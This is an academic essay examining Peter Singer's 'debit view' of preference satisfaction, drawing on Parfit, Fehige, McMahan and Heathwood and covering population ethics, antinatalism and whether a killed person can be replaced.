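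Partial satisfaction raises another problem. Suppose a violinist wants to learn all six of Bach's sonatas and partitas for solo violin but learns only four. If she has one desire of strength 6, we might count it as unsatisfied and enter a debit of 6. If she has six desires of strength 1, the debit is only 2. We could avoid the difference by reducing a debit in proportion to how much of a desire someone satisfies, but this does not suit every case. Someone who wants to cross a desert and gets two-thirds of the way has not satisfied two-thirds of her desire in any sense that matters to her.

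Some desires lapse without being satisfied. A boy of six badly wants to drive trains, and by twelve he has lost interest. If the debit remains, we are still counting a desire that nobody has any more, and nearly everyone will accumulate a large debit from childhood. If the debit disappears, we could cancel debits by getting people to stop wanting things. As far as a prisoner's wish for freedom was concerned, a drug that removed the wish would then be as good as releasing him. McMahan raises the question only in passing, when he says that a frustrated desire would be a permanent privation "unless, perhaps, ceasing to have a frustrated desire would eliminate the privation".

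However Singer treats lapsed desires, he needs a different rule for desires cut off by death. If we kill Anna, who wanted to live, she no longer has any desires. If a debit disappears whenever someone loses the desire, then killing her clears all her debits, including the one for her wish to live. Singer holds that killing her thwarts that wish, so he must say that a debit can outlast the person. He might distinguish between losing a desire by changing one's mind and losing it by dying, which is reasonable, but he would have to add that distinction to the ledger model.

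Counting the years of waiting makes the problem worse. If Tom dies after living with his tenth desire for five years, his debit for it is 5. If he had lived the full twenty years, it would have been 20, so his early death seems to improve the balance. Singer could prevent this by adding a large final debit for whatever a death thwarts, but he would then have to say how large, and whether it depends on how long the person would otherwise have lived.

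### Fehige's antifrustrationism

The philosopher Christoph Fehige defends a very similar position, which he calls antifrustrationism. *Antifrustrationism*, a summary by the research organisation Center on Long-Term Risk, quotes his statement that "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences". He holds that a frustrated preference is bad but a satisfied one is no better than none, so the formula −U fits both his position and the debit view. Fehige published it in 1998, long after Singer's reply to Hart, in a symposium on possible preferences to which Singer also contributed. Fehige and Singer differ mainly in what they think matters besides preferences. In the preface to the collection, Fehige and Wessels endorse the belief that morality is in essence "all about welfare, and welfare all about preferences". An antifrustrationist who believes this cannot say that even the first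 being's life, in which every preference is satisfied, makes the world better by being good for the being who lives it. Singer in 2011 could still say that such a life adds value of another kind, such as pleasure or knowledge.

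## Is a new desire that gets satisfied ever good for the one who has it?

We can test the neutrality claim without creating anyone, by asking whether an existing person's life goes better if she acquires a new desire and gets what she wants. On a popular view that *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires* calls the Satisfaction Thesis, a gardener who wants her tulips to survive the winter is better off if they do, and the more she wants it, the more she gains. Singer can agree that she is better off than if the tulips had died. But on the debit view, as far as her preferences are concerned, she is no better off than if she had never cared about tulips.

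### A craving and a red tree

One of the best examples in support of Singer's view comes from Parfit, who used it for a different purpose. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, but if you go without for an hour, the desire becomes very painful. Parfit will give you all the supplies you need. Apart from this, your days will go on as they do now.

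Parfit criticises what he calls a summative theory, which adds points for each of a person's satisfied desires and subtracts points for each frustrated one, according to their strength. Suppose each morning's craving has a strength of 10, and your wish not to be an addict has a strength of 100. After a year, the drug scores 3,650 − 100 = 3,550, so on this theory Parfit has done you a great favour. He finds this implausible and thinks that having and satisfying the cravings is "in no way better for you". On the debit view, the cravings add nothing and the score is −100, which seems much nearer the truth.

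Parfit points out that if we defend the summative theory by ignoring desires that people would rather not have, we must also ignore a person's desire for her great pain to stop, since she would rather not have that desire either. The debit view doesn't need to exclude these desires. It treats the craving and the desire for relief the same way and gives a plausible answer about both.

Unlike Singer, Parfit proposed that we count only *global* preferences, which are preferences about one's life, or some part of it, considered as a whole. You would prefer a life without the drug, so the addiction is bad for you even if you get your injection every morning. Someone who accepts this can still hold that satisfying a global preference is positively good. The drug case is a reason to doubt that satisfying every desire is a benefit, but satisfying some desires may still be one.

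Another of Parfit's examples suggests that some satisfied new desires are good for the person who has them. He can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*. He would be mildly glad to have gone to the party and very glad to have read the play, so he concludes that the play would give him a better evening. On the debit view, both evenings score zero, because he gets what he wants on each. Singer might reply that Parfit would enjoy the play more. But Parfit thinks it stretches the ordinary meaning of "pleasure" to say that the play would give him more of it than an evening of eating, drinking and laughing with friends.

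In *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, the philosopher Chris Heathwood doubts that the drug case is possible, because you are supposed to feel no pleasure even though you strongly want the injection, notice it happening and still want it as it happens. If you do feel pleasure, the drug is hard to distinguish from a harmless food that a friend introduces you to, and that you come to crave and can have every day, like morning coffee. Most of us would not mind acquiring that taste. Heathwood also thinks the word "addiction" distorts our judgement, since psychologists normally reserve it for cravings that cause distress or harm.

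If we can imagine a craving without pleasure, it may be less than a full desire. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes two kinds of wanting, being merely disposed to try to get something and being genuinely attracted to it. Your morning craving could be only a disposition to reach for the syringe. If so, someone who thinks that satisfying genuine attractions is good for us could agree with Parfit about the drug and still reject the neutrality claim.

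*A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (Fehige 1998) defends the same neutrality claim as Singer. Fehige's best-known example avoids the question of pleasure. Suppose we give someone a pill that makes her want a certain tree to be red, and then we paint the tree red. Her desire is not for an experience, and she need never see the tree. We have given her a satisfied desire, but it is hard to believe that we have done her any good.

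The problem with the red tree example is that the tree may do the woman no good simply because it is not part of her life. Parfit describes meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting him to be cured. The stranger later recovers, but Parfit never hears of it. Parfit thinks it implausible that the recovery makes his own life go better, even though his desire came from ordinary sympathy rather than a pill.

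A better test would involve a desire about one's own life whose satisfaction one doesn't feel. Suppose a woman's friends have always been honest with her, but she has never cared whether they are. A pill makes her care a great deal, and nothing else changes. She now has a strong desire about her own life that is already satisfied. Many people would say she has gained nothing, because her friends were just as honest before. Others would say that she now values something worth valuing, and that this is an improvement. The case for neutrality seems to weaken as the thing wanted becomes more worthwhile.

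### Exchanging one set of desires for another

The debit view has another advantage when someone could replace most of her desires at once. In an example of Heathwood's, a billionaire offers you a new life in a city, with friends and a career, none of which appeals to you. You would never see your present friends or family again. But a pill would gradually make you want the new life and stop missing the old one, and you would end up satisfying far more of your desires than if you had stayed home.

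Very few people with a decent life would consider the offer. Heathwood wouldn't either, but he thinks the new life would be better for him, so he has to explain why refusing it isn't irrational. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, a forum post about a similar pill, suggests instead that taking the pill could be worse for a person who would rather honour the attachments she has.

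The debit view can support this suggestion. Suppose you have 100 desires, all of strength 1, and would satisfy 90 of them if you stayed at home. If you left, all 100 would go unsatisfied, but you would acquire 300 new desires and satisfy 298 of them. On the summative theory, staying scores 80 and leaving scores 298 − 102 = 196. On the debit view, staying scores −10 and leaving scores −102, and no number of satisfied new desires could raise the score for leaving. This is Singer's answer to Hart applied within one life.

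But the answer depends on counting your old desires after the pill has removed them. If a desire stops counting once you lose it, then leaving scores only −2, and you should go on the debit view too. We can also explain refusing the billionaire's offer without the debit view. McMahan holds that new desires make someone's life better only if she remains psychologically continuous with her earlier self to a high degree. Otherwise, he thinks, she loses the basis for her self-interested concern about the future. A person who refuses the offer for this reason can still welcome new desires that grow out of the life she has.

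### Desires that give a reason to go on living

McMahan's own objections to the debit view start from Bernard Williams's distinction between conditional and categorical desires. A *conditional* desire matters only if one is going to remain alive. Wanting a drink of water with tomorrow's lunch, for example, does not give someone a reason to stay alive. A *categorical* desire does give a person a reason to go on living in order to satisfy it, as when a novelist wants to live long enough to finish her book. McMahan accepts that satisfying a purely conditional desire only helps us avoid being badly off, but he argues that acquiring and satisfying categorical desires makes us positively well off.

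A defender of the debit view can agree that the novelist has a reason to live, since dying now would leave a debit that finishing the book would cancel. But the defender denies that she is better off than if she had never wanted to write a book. Williams's distinction does not settle whether she is, because a desire can give her an excellent reason to stay alive once she has it, even if she had no reason to acquire it.

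To show that a new desire that gets satisfied can be good for the person who acquires it, McMahan looks at how a life develops. We begin with no desires, then acquire conditional ones, and form categorical desires only as we mature. If developing and satisfying these did not add to our well-being, he argues, preferences could never make a life good. Unless something besides preferences has value, we would have "no well-being at all, only ill-being and neutral-being", and even someone who got everything she wanted would reach only a neutral level.

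McMahan goes too far when he infers that there could then be "no such thing as preference-dependent value". It would still be much better for the novelist to satisfy her desire than to have it frustrated. Similarly, we value freedom from toothache without thinking that every painless hour is a positive benefit. But he is right that the debit view caps the value of satisfying a preference at zero, which leads to some odd comparisons.

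In another of Parfit's examples, he could have either fifty years in which he achieves great things and loves and is loved by many people, or an indefinitely long life that is barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. If we add up satisfied desires, the long life is eventually better, which Parfit does not believe. The debit view avoids this result because it holds that additional satisfied desires add nothing. But it also implies that, as far as preferences go, the fifty splendid years are no better than fifty dull years in which someone wants very little and gets it.

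Heathwood defends the result that Parfit rejects. He compares the fifty years with a life twice as long in which each year is about 95 per cent as good. Nearly everyone would choose the longer life. If we repeat the step often enough, we reach an enormously long, drab life, which must then be better than the original fifty years. One can doubt the later steps, but the debit view has trouble with the first. Another fifty years almost as good as the last look like an enormous gain, but on the debit view, the desires that someone would form and satisfy in those years cannot contribute to that gain.

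A defender has to explain the gain in some other way. Perhaps the person already wanted a long life, or the additional years contain enjoyment that is good in itself. Singer could give either answer in 2011, but Fehige thinks welfare depends entirely on preferences, so he could appeal to enjoyment only by explaining its value in terms of preferences.

### The need for new aims

Once the novelist has finished her book, her desire to finish it no longer gives her a reason to live. McMahan observes that we are always satisfying categorical desires, so we need to develop new ones for our lives to stay good. But on the debit view, if the novelist wants nothing else, she loses nothing by never wanting anything again, as far as her preferences are concerned.

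A defender of the debit view could reply that most people already want to go on having a good life or to have something to work towards. A new project would then be valuable as a means to satisfying a desire the novelist already had, just as the walker's appetite was in Singer's example.

McMahan anticipates this reply and thinks it empties the preference theory of its content. On the debit view, he argues, continuing to have a good life could only consist in continuing to satisfy the desires one already has. He also sees no reason why anyone would wish to develop new desires if satisfying them would do her no good and she would risk frustration.

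This rejoinder succeeds against a wish for "a good life". If a good life is one without frustrated desires, the novelist already has it when she has finished her book and wants nothing more, so that wish gives her no reason to start another book. If she thinks another book would make her life better, she must have some other idea of what makes a life good.

But the defender can describe the standing wish more concretely, as the novelist's wish to spend her life writing. She cannot satisfy this wish without taking up new books, and she can want to write for its own sake, as someone else might want to live by the sea. Preference theories do not usually require people to show that what they want is good for them before their wanting it counts. McMahan's question about why anyone would want new desires is therefore less damaging than it looks.

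A standing wish for new aims may not help Singer, because he counts the desires we would have if we were fully informed. Some people want new aims only because they believe that pursuing and achieving them will make their lives better. If the debit view is true and aims have no other value, that belief is false, and an informed person might give up the wish. The wish helps Singer only with people who would keep it after learning that new aims don't benefit them in the way they supposed.

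Some people also benefit from desires that serve no earlier wish. Heathwood imagines having no desire to try an unfamiliar cuisine and preferring his usual food, which barely excites him, even though he would love the new food if he tried it. Similarly, a man might be content with his quiet evenings until his niece gives him binoculars, and then spend thirty delighted years watching birds. Our only evidence that he had always wanted an absorbing hobby would be that we need such a wish to explain his gain.

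Enjoyment explains the gain much better, and Singer can say that the enjoyment was good, not the satisfaction of the birdwatcher's new desires. Whether he can separate the two depends on what pleasure is. Parfit argues that the pleasures of satisfying an intense thirst, listening to music and solving an intellectual problem share no distinctive quality. On his account, they are all pleasures because we want these experiences while we are having them. If that is also all that makes them good, the birdwatcher's enjoyment is good because he has and satisfies a series of desires about his present experience. Those desires are new, so on the debit view satisfying them adds nothing, and the enjoyment has no value either.

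To avoid this, a defender could hold that pleasure is a single distinctive feeling. Heathwood notes that this theory still has supporters, but they have to answer Parfit's point about how different pleasures feel from one another. Or the defender could accept that wanting an experience makes it pleasant, but claim that the value belongs to the pleasant experience and not to the satisfied desire. This position is consistent, but it makes the disagreement with McMahan much smaller. Giving someone a desire for what he is experiencing would now create something good, which is very close to what McMahan wanted to establish.

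### Striving

McMahan also thinks that part of the good lies in trying to get what we want. He quotes Bertrand Russell, who wrote in *The Conquest of Happiness* (1930) about rich people who can gratify every whim without effort. Such a man, if he is still unhappy, may conclude that human life is wretched. Russell replies that the man has overlooked the fact that to be happy, a person must lack a few of the things he wants. McMahan takes this as a direct challenge to the idea that an unsatisfied desire is only a privation.

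Thirst is a poor model for many desires. A thirsty man would be glad to have water at once, but a mathematician who has just begun work on a problem would not be glad to find somebody else's proof on her desk. Singer can explain this by saying that she wants to prove the theorem herself, so somebody else's proof leaves her desire frustrated. He can also point out that Russell was writing about happiness, so the value of effort may lie in how much people enjoy it.

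Suppose, though, that she works on the proof for ten years and never finds it, but is glad to have spent her time that way. The debit view counts this as one frustrated desire. If the years of work were good for her, the view misses something good, but that good can't be a satisfied desire, because she never got what she wanted. Striving therefore supports the claim that satisfying new desires is good less than McMahan supposes. It supports giving people desires they will find worthwhile to pursue, whether or not they succeed.

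### Relief and attraction

The debit image fits best where someone wants to be rid of something, such as pain, cold or a craving. It also fits idle wishes like the one about the red tree, at least in that satisfying them seems to add nothing. McMahan's distinction between conditional and categorical desires does not quite pick out the desires that the image fits. A man falsely accused of theft may want to live until he has cleared his name. This desire is categorical, but satisfying it mostly returns him to where he was before the accusation, and he would rather never have needed to satisfy it. Someone who hopes for a good seat at tomorrow's concert has only a conditional desire, yet she wants more than relief from the discomfort of wanting it. It seems to matter more whether a person is trying to escape something or is attracted to it.

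The image fits least well when people are attracted to something worthwhile, such as friendship, understanding a proof or playing Bach. Parfit ends his appendix with a theory that would explain why, though he does not commit himself to it. On this theory, knowledge, mutual love and the awareness of beauty may have little or no value for someone who neither enjoys nor wants them. Pleasure in many other things may also have no value. But having knowledge or love while strongly wanting them may be very good, because the value of a whole need not be the sum of the values of its parts.

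On this theory, the pill cases are a poor guide to desires in general. A desire for a red tree adds nothing because it has nothing worthwhile to combine with, whereas coming to love Bach could turn a tedious hour with the violin into a good one. Singer could keep his debit view by classifying the good hour as preference-independent value. But the hour would have been worth little to a violinist who did not want to play, so its value depends on her desire.

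## What follows for a happy life with some desires left unsatisfied?

Almost nobody gets everything they want, however well their life goes. On the debit view, each unsatisfied desire leaves a debit, and satisfied desires add no credit to offset it. Nearly every life therefore ends with a negative balance, while someone who never exists has a balance of zero. Singer himself drew the conclusion, in 1993 and again in 2011, that it would have been better if none of us had been born.

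The objection holds even if people's lives generally go well. Suppose a woman has 50,000 desires, satisfies all but one of them and dies content at ninety. The unsatisfied desire still leaves a debit, so on the debit view it was wrong, other things being equal, to bring her into existence. Philosophers call the general view that it is wrong to cause individuals to exist "antinatalism".

The phrase "other things being equal" allows for the parents' desires. If a couple badly want a child, having one may cancel a larger debit than the child will leave. But this only postpones the problem. Suppose that every generation is the same size, that each person's unsatisfied desires leave a debit of 5, and that going childless against one's wishes adds another 20. If the present generation has no children, the extra debit is 20 per person. If people have children for ten more generations, the last generation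 bears that 20 instead, and the ten additional generations add 50 for each person alive today. Since humanity will presumably die out at some point, the total debit is smaller the sooner people stop having children.

On the debit view, no life would be worth starting for the sake of the preferences in it, but many lives would still be worth continuing. McMahan is therefore only partly right when he writes that on this view "No one's life could be worth living". The view doesn't imply that anyone should die sooner, since killing people thwarts their wish to go on living.

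Newborn babies are a harder case. On Singer's account, a newborn has no desires about its future, so killing it painlessly would thwart none. If it lives, some of its later desires will go unsatisfied, as everyone's do, and leave a debit. As far as the baby's own preferences go, the debit view therefore counts in favour of killing it. The parents' wishes would nearly always outweigh this reason, but most people would deny that there is any such reason.

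### A minimum level of satisfaction

In the 1993 edition, Singer suggested that we might save the debit view by stipulating a level of satisfaction, short of getting everything one wants, that is enough to overcome the debit we open by creating someone. He proposed the level at which a life ceases to be worth living from the perspective of the person living it. A child who will satisfy 95 of her 100 preferences would presumably be well above this level, so it would no longer be wrong to create her. Singer called this "a little ad hoc", but thought that a plausible version of preference utilitarianism might be able to incorporate it.

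Singer does not say how to score a life above the level of satisfaction needed to overcome the debit. "Overcoming" the debit might mean that we write off whatever remains of it, so that the life counts as zero. Or it might mean that any satisfaction above the level counts as a gain. Suppose the level is 70 satisfied preferences out of 100.

| Preferences satisfied | Debit view without a threshold | Remaining debit written off | Surplus counts as a gain |
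|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 95 of 100 | −5 | 0 | +25 |
| 80 of 100 | −20 | 0 | +10 |
| 20 of 100 | −80 | −80 | −50 |

If we cancel the remaining debit, creating a happy child is neutral and creating a miserable one is wrong, which is what Singer wanted. But he can no longer explain what Parfit's two women did wrong. Each has a child who satisfies 80 preferences when she could have had one who satisfied 95, and a life of either kind now scores zero. Adjusting the level won't help if we keep to Singer's proposal for where to set it, because Parfit stipulates that the child with the defect has a life worth living.

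If the surplus counts as a gain, the two women again do something wrong, because 10 is less than 25. But then we have a reason to create happy children, and Hart's objection applies again. The satisfied preferences of each new person above the threshold add something positive, so enough new people could make up for thwarting Anna's wish to live. The threshold therefore avoids counting the happy child's life as a loss, but it gives up one of the results for which Singer adopted the ledger.

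The write-off also has an odd effect near the level. A child who satisfies 70 preferences scores 0, and a child who satisfies 69 scores −31. We could narrow this gap by counting only the shortfall from the level, which would give the second child −1, but that would also reduce the miserable child's debit from 80 to 50.

Singer was right to find the stipulation ad hoc. Satisfying a desire cancels only the debit for that desire. If someone learns Greek but never sees Athens, learning Greek doesn't cancel the debit for Athens. To write off the five unsatisfied desires of a person who satisfies 95, we need some credit from the other 95, and the debit view denies that they produce any. Similarly, a bank might have reasons to forgive the rest of a debt once 70 per cent has been repaid, but those reasons wouldn't follow from the fact that a repayment cancels a debt.

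We also can't apply the write-off to people who already exist. If Anna's life is well above the level, stealing her bicycle may frustrate one more of her desires without bringing her below it, and the theft would then not count as harming her. Singer would therefore have to write off an unsatisfied desire when we decide whether to create someone whose life would be above the level, but count the same desire when we decide how to treat her once she exists.

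Where the level is set is also a problem. A woman who judges that her life is worth living presumably finds something good in it, and doesn't just note that her debits are small. If she judged by debits alone, no life with an unsatisfied desire would count as worth living. A preference utilitarian could reply that she prefers her life as a whole to not having lived, but she has that preference only because she exists, so on the debit view satisfying it merely cancels another debit. The level therefore seems to rely on a positive value that the debit view doesn't count.

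### The trek to Thyangboche

In 1993, Singer also suggested replacing the ledger with the image of a voyage, taken from Shakespeare's phrase "life's uncertain voyage". He had already used the phrase as the title of an essay in *Metaphysics and morality* (1987), a collection in honour of the utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart.

Singer imagines that he is considering a trek to Thyangboche Monastery in Nepal, at the base of Mount Everest. He has always loved high mountains and has never been to the Himalayas. If the Nepalese government bans tourism while he is still considering the trip, he will be a little disappointed. He will be much more disappointed if he has already arranged time off work and bought a non-refundable ticket, or has walked a long way towards the monastery.

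Singer compares a life to a journey. If we decide not to have a child, we prevent a journey from starting, but there is no traveller whose plans we upset. As a person grows up, she sets goals, at first tentatively, and works towards them, so ending her life becomes increasingly wrong. Near the end of life, death may again be less of a tragedy, because she has either done most of what she might have achieved or is now unlikely to do it. Zuolo (2016), in *What's the Point of Self-consciousness?*, reports that Singer's 1987 essay argued that people already think along these lines, since how hard we try to keep seriously ill people alive generally depends on their age.

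Comparing life to a journey helps with the remaining debit because we don't usually judge a journey by adding up everything that went wrong. A walker who reaches the monastery but misses a side valley she had hoped to see has still had a successful trek. Similarly, we needn't regard a happy person's life as a loss because she never learned Portuguese. But a miserable child sets out on a journey that Singer describes as "doomed to disappointment and frustration", so it is still wrong to create that child.

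To get this result, Singer has to give up the ledger, not just amend it. Making each debit grow with the effort someone puts in would make the objection worse. A lexicographer who works on a dictionary for thirty years and dies at the letter S would leave a far larger debit than someone who only daydreamed about writing one. We would then have a reason to create people who never attempt anything difficult.

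But without the ledger, it is unclear whether a successful journey is better than no journey at all. If it is, we have a reason to send out more successful travellers, much as we do on the total view. If it isn't, we need to know why the parts that succeed can make up for the parts that fail but can't add anything beyond that. Singer's remark that the model doesn't commit us to an obligation to have more children is compatible with either answer, because we can have a reason to do something without being obliged to do it. His trek doesn't help us choose between the answers, because he loved mountains before he thought of going to Nepal. A good trek would therefore satisfy a wish he already had, whereas a child who hasn't been conceived has no such wish.

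Singer's journey image also relies on disappointment, which death need not involve. As he buys his ticket and starts walking, he stands to be more disappointed if he has to turn back, but a woman killed in her sleep is never disappointed. To apply the image to her, Singer has to say that it is bad for a person's efforts to come to nothing even if she never finds out. This position appears in *saving lives vs creating lives*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, as part of an argument that death prevents future goods and is also bad in itself because it interrupts and thwarts important plans, projects and goals. Unlike the ledger, this argument leaves room for positive goods in a life, so one could accept it and see nothing regrettable in creating a happy person with a few unmet desires.

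Past effort is a doubtful measure of how bad an interruption is, though. If a better trek became available the day after Singer bought his ticket, having paid for the first one would not be a good reason to go on it. He could reply that effort usually shows how much someone wants to reach a goal, and that people also want their past efforts not to have been pointless. Both claims seem true. But then killing an ambitious person is worse because her desires are stronger or more numerous, and comparing life to a journey adds little to what a preference utilitarian would already say.

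Suzanne Uniacke, whom Zuolo quotes, points out a difficulty about goals that someone would not have reached. If killing is wrong because it prevents people from fulfilling their preferences, then something is lost when we extinguish even a slight preference that would have been fulfilled. But extinguishing an intense preference that was going to fail anyway prevents something bad. Suppose a mathematician has spent thirty years on a proof that she will soon discover to be hopeless. On the journey model, her investment should make it especially wrong to kill her now. On the reasoning Uniacke describes, her death would spare her the failure, as far as the proof is concerned. Singer can say that she has plenty of other goals, but he needs to explain whether her investment in this one still counts.

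### Three universes

In 2011 Singer answered the objection differently, beginning with a comparison of two imaginary universes. The Nonsentient Universe never contains sentient life. The Peopled Universe contains several billion self-aware beings who have loving relationships and friends, do fulfilling work, bring up children and add to their understanding of the world. They cherish the forests and animals that were there before them, and some of their literature and music is as good as Shakespeare's and Mozart's. They prevent or relieve many forms of suffering, but they are mortal and cannot satisfy all their desires.

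Singer later adds the Happy Sheep Universe as a challenge to hedonistic utilitarians. Its only sentient beings are sheep with plenty of grass. The lambs play, grow up and reproduce, and once their offspring are mature, they die quickly and without suffering. Anyone who prefers a surplus of pleasure to no pleasure must prefer this universe to the Nonsentient Universe. Whether a hedonist must also prefer it to the Peopled Universe depends on how much pleasure each contains and on how we compare the pleasures of people and sheep.

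Kazez considers how a preference utilitarian would rank the three universes. She argues that if every satisfied preference is a positive good, the Peopled Universe comes first, because people have many more desires than sheep. On the debit view, the Nonsentient Universe comes first. To see why, suppose there are 5 billion people who each satisfy 95 of their 100 preferences, and 20 billion sheep that each satisfy all 10 of theirs.

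| Way of counting | Nonsentient | Happy Sheep | Peopled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Satisfied minus unsatisfied preferences | 0 | +200 billion | +450 billion |
| Debit view | 0 | 0 | −25 billion |

The ranking in the top row depends on the numbers. With 50 billion sheep, the sheep's total would be 500 billion, which is higher than the people's. In the bottom row, adding sheep changes nothing. The sheep need not have any uncancelled debits, although Kazez says that both inhabited universes contain them. The sheep have all the grass they want, and if they have no desires about the future, a swift death thwarts none. The Happy Sheep Universe then ties with the empty one, and only the universe of people, with its friendships and music, is worse than the empty one.

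Singer finds it obvious that a universe with either the people or the sheep is better than the Nonsentient Universe. But he admits that it is hard to find an argument about such basic values that would persuade someone who disagrees. He says a preference utilitarian could "bite the bullet" and hold that the Nonsentient Universe is as good as the Peopled Universe, and might explain our reluctance to agree as the result of an evolved instinct to reproduce and care for our offspring.

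This concession understates what the debit view implies. If the people in the Peopled Universe have any unsatisfied desires, the Nonsentient Universe is better, not just equally good, which is why Singer regarded the remaining debit as a serious objection. To judge the two equally good, a preference utilitarian would have to disregard the remaining debits, and Singer had already called the 1993 device for doing so ad hoc.

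The evolutionary explanation is not very convincing either. It might explain why we want there to be children, but it less easily explains why a universe of contented sheep seems better than an empty one. Perhaps our feelings about babies extend to lambs. But evolution also gave us our horror of pain and frustration, so someone who dismisses our attraction to happy lives because it evolved would need a reason not to dismiss that horror too. Without that horror, we would have little reason to think that unsatisfied desires are debits.

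The comparison also leaves open whether it was good that any actual people came to exist. Singer stresses that the Peopled Universe is not our universe, which may contain more suffering than happiness. He claims only that if life were really good for everyone, without terrible suffering, it would be better than no life at all. So the philosopher David Benatar, whom Kazez associates with a preference for the empty universe, could be right about our world even if Singer is right about the imaginary one.

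### Value that does not depend on preferences

Singer explains why the Peopled Universe is better by distinguishing preference-dependent value from preference-independent value. Preference-dependent value requires beings with preferences and is tied to the preferences of those particular beings. On the debit view, the people's preferences can at best make their universe as good as the empty one, so if the Peopled Universe is better, its advantage must come from preference-independent value.

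Singer leaves open what has this value. Sidgwick thought that only desirable consciousness is good for its own sake, and that such consciousness is pleasure. One might hold that love, friendship, knowledge and the appreciation of beauty are also valuable. Singer says he designed his description of the Peopled Universe to suit a variety of such views.

Singer leaves open what has preference-independent value, so the existence of such value doesn't by itself tell us how many people there should be. In an online comment, Leslie Francis worried about what would happen to the population problem if there were intrinsic value in bringing possible people into existence. Singer replied that it depends on what we think has intrinsic value. If we thought the greatest value lay in experiences of solitude amid vast wilderness, for example, a crowded planet would be a bad one. This answers Francis, but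 it also means that Singer's ranking of the universes depends on the particular goods he puts into them. The general point that other values are possible would not persuade someone who thought that only satisfied preferences mattered.

Jan Narveson, the early critic of the total view, also left a comment, denying that there is any "value independent of preferences". He could not understand why anyone would prefer an empty universe to one full of interesting people, but he thought that people who did had weird preferences and were entitled to them. Singer answered that a legal or political right to an opinion doesn't settle whether it is true. People are free to claim, for instance, that a world would be no worse if billions of its animals suffered greatly instead of very few. Singer said that whether there is a fact they have got wrong was too big a question to answer there. He recommended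 Parfit's *On What Matters*, then about to appear, in which Parfit argues that there are such facts.

Singer's distinction makes sense even if Narveson is right about the source of value. Suppose that when we call the Peopled Universe better, we are only expressing a preference. We prefer that there be love and music, not merely that nobody's desire for them go unsatisfied, since no such desire goes unsatisfied in the Nonsentient Universe either. So someone who agrees with Narveson can still value more than the satisfaction of the inhabitants' desires. But if the ranking only expresses our preference, it gives a person with the opposite preference no reason to change her mind, and Singer wants to do more than state his own preference.

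Other commentators disagreed about whether Singer was entitled to combine the two kinds of value. R. G. Frey complained that Singer asserted that we can combine theories of pleasure and theories of desire but didn't show that the result is consistent. David Sztybel thought it would be worse to ignore a real kind of value just to keep the theory simple. Sztybel's point seems right as far as it goes, and it is consistent to hold that two things matter. But Singer also has to say how much each matters, and he admits that it isn't easy to see what we should do when they conflict.

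### The happy child in the 2011 view

Preference-independent value lets Singer explain why it is not wrong to have a happy child who will leave a small debit. Suppose that the pleasure, love and knowledge in her life count as 60 and her unsatisfied desires count as −5. If we can put these figures on one scale, creating her makes things better by 55. Creating a miserable child whose pain counts as −60 and whose unsatisfied desires count as −80 makes things worse by 140.

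The debit view was supposed to make creating the happy child neutral, but the added value makes it good. McMahan quotes a similar point from the 2011 edition, where Singer says that if we do something bad by knowingly creating a miserable being, it is difficult to explain why we do not do something good by knowingly creating a happy one. Singer seems to have wanted the debit view to explain why creating a happy being is not good, while also holding a theory of value on which it is good.

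Part of the asymmetry remains, because the reason not to create the miserable child is stronger than the reason to create the happy one. In the example, misery counts twice, as pain and as a frustrated desire for the pain to stop, whereas the happy child's satisfied desires add no value beyond that of her pleasure. This fits the view that creating a happy child is good but not very important, though it will not satisfy people who think the child's happiness is no reason to create her at all.

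On the 2011 view, a person's desires still never make it better that she exists. Suppose two possible children would have equally joyful, loving and knowledgeable lives, but one would also have many unfulfilled hopes. The view implies that we should prefer to create the other. That may be the right choice if the hopes would only torment the child, but it is less clearly right if she would care about politics and art in ways the other, more placid child would not.

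In a discussion below her post, Kazez wrote that the debit view was not entirely satisfactory. She thinks that having certain preferences is good in itself, such as caring who is president or what music one listens to. This is good even if one doesn't get what one wants, and better still if one does. She adds that a pluralist might account for this by valuing intelligence and autonomy, which would allow Singer to keep the debit view and count the benefit separately. But if Kazez is right, acquiring a preference can be good before anyone satisfies it, and a person may be better off with some unmet desires than without them. Describing every new desire as a debit would then be misleading.

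Singer no longer defends the 2011 combination. In *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)*, Singer (2025) calls it awkward and offers the excuse that he began to doubt preference utilitarianism around the time he had to deliver the new edition to his publisher. He also says that McMahan's essay "ably indicates the difficulties" that the combination gets him into. The most serious difficulty is that if the joys of a new life can outweigh the desires it will leave unsatisfied, the joys of enough new lives might also outweigh the wish of someone who already exists, such as Anna, to go on living.

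## Does the debit view show that an existing person cannot be replaced?

If we count only preferences, the debit view gives Singer the answer he wanted to give Hart. Suppose Anna's wish to live has a strength of 10 and her other plans have a combined strength of 20. If nobody kills her, she will live as long as she hopes to and carry out her plans. She will also form new desires with a combined strength of 50, and the ones she doesn't satisfy will have a combined strength of 3. Ben, or anyone else we create in her place, will have 100 preferences, each of strength 1, and satisfy 95 of them.

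| What happens | Debit view | Total view |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anna lives | −3 | +74 |
| Someone kills Anna and nobody replaces her | −30 | −30 |
| Ben replaces Anna | −35 | +60 |
| Two people like Ben replace Anna | −40 | +150 |

On the total view, Ben alone does not quite make up for Anna, but two people like him more than make up for her. On the debit view, each additional person like Ben makes things slightly worse. Even a million newcomers who got everything they wanted would leave the sum at −30.

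This result holds only if Anna's wishes outweigh the frustrations ahead of her, as most people's presumably do. If someone had only a faint wish to live and years of disappointment to come, an early death could be better on the debit view, whether or not anyone replaced them.

Mark Bernstein, a philosopher who commented on the extract Singer published online in 2011, was not convinced. He asked what principled reason a preference utilitarian could have against killing him and replacing him with someone "virtually my clone" who would satisfy more preferences. Singer gave him the same answer he had given Hart, and added that he did not see why it mattered that the replacement was a clone.

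A replacement's resemblance to Anna could matter, because a close copy might satisfy some of her own preferences. If she wants her novel finished and her children looked after, a copy with her talents and affections could do both. Suppose these wishes account for 15 of the 30, so that her death leaves a debit of 15. The copy still cannot satisfy her wish to go on living herself, because being exactly like someone is not enough for being that person. In a note to *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable*, Persson supports this by imagining that the particles that originally made him up come together on a distant planet to form a being just like him. Two people would then resemble him, and he cannot be both of them.

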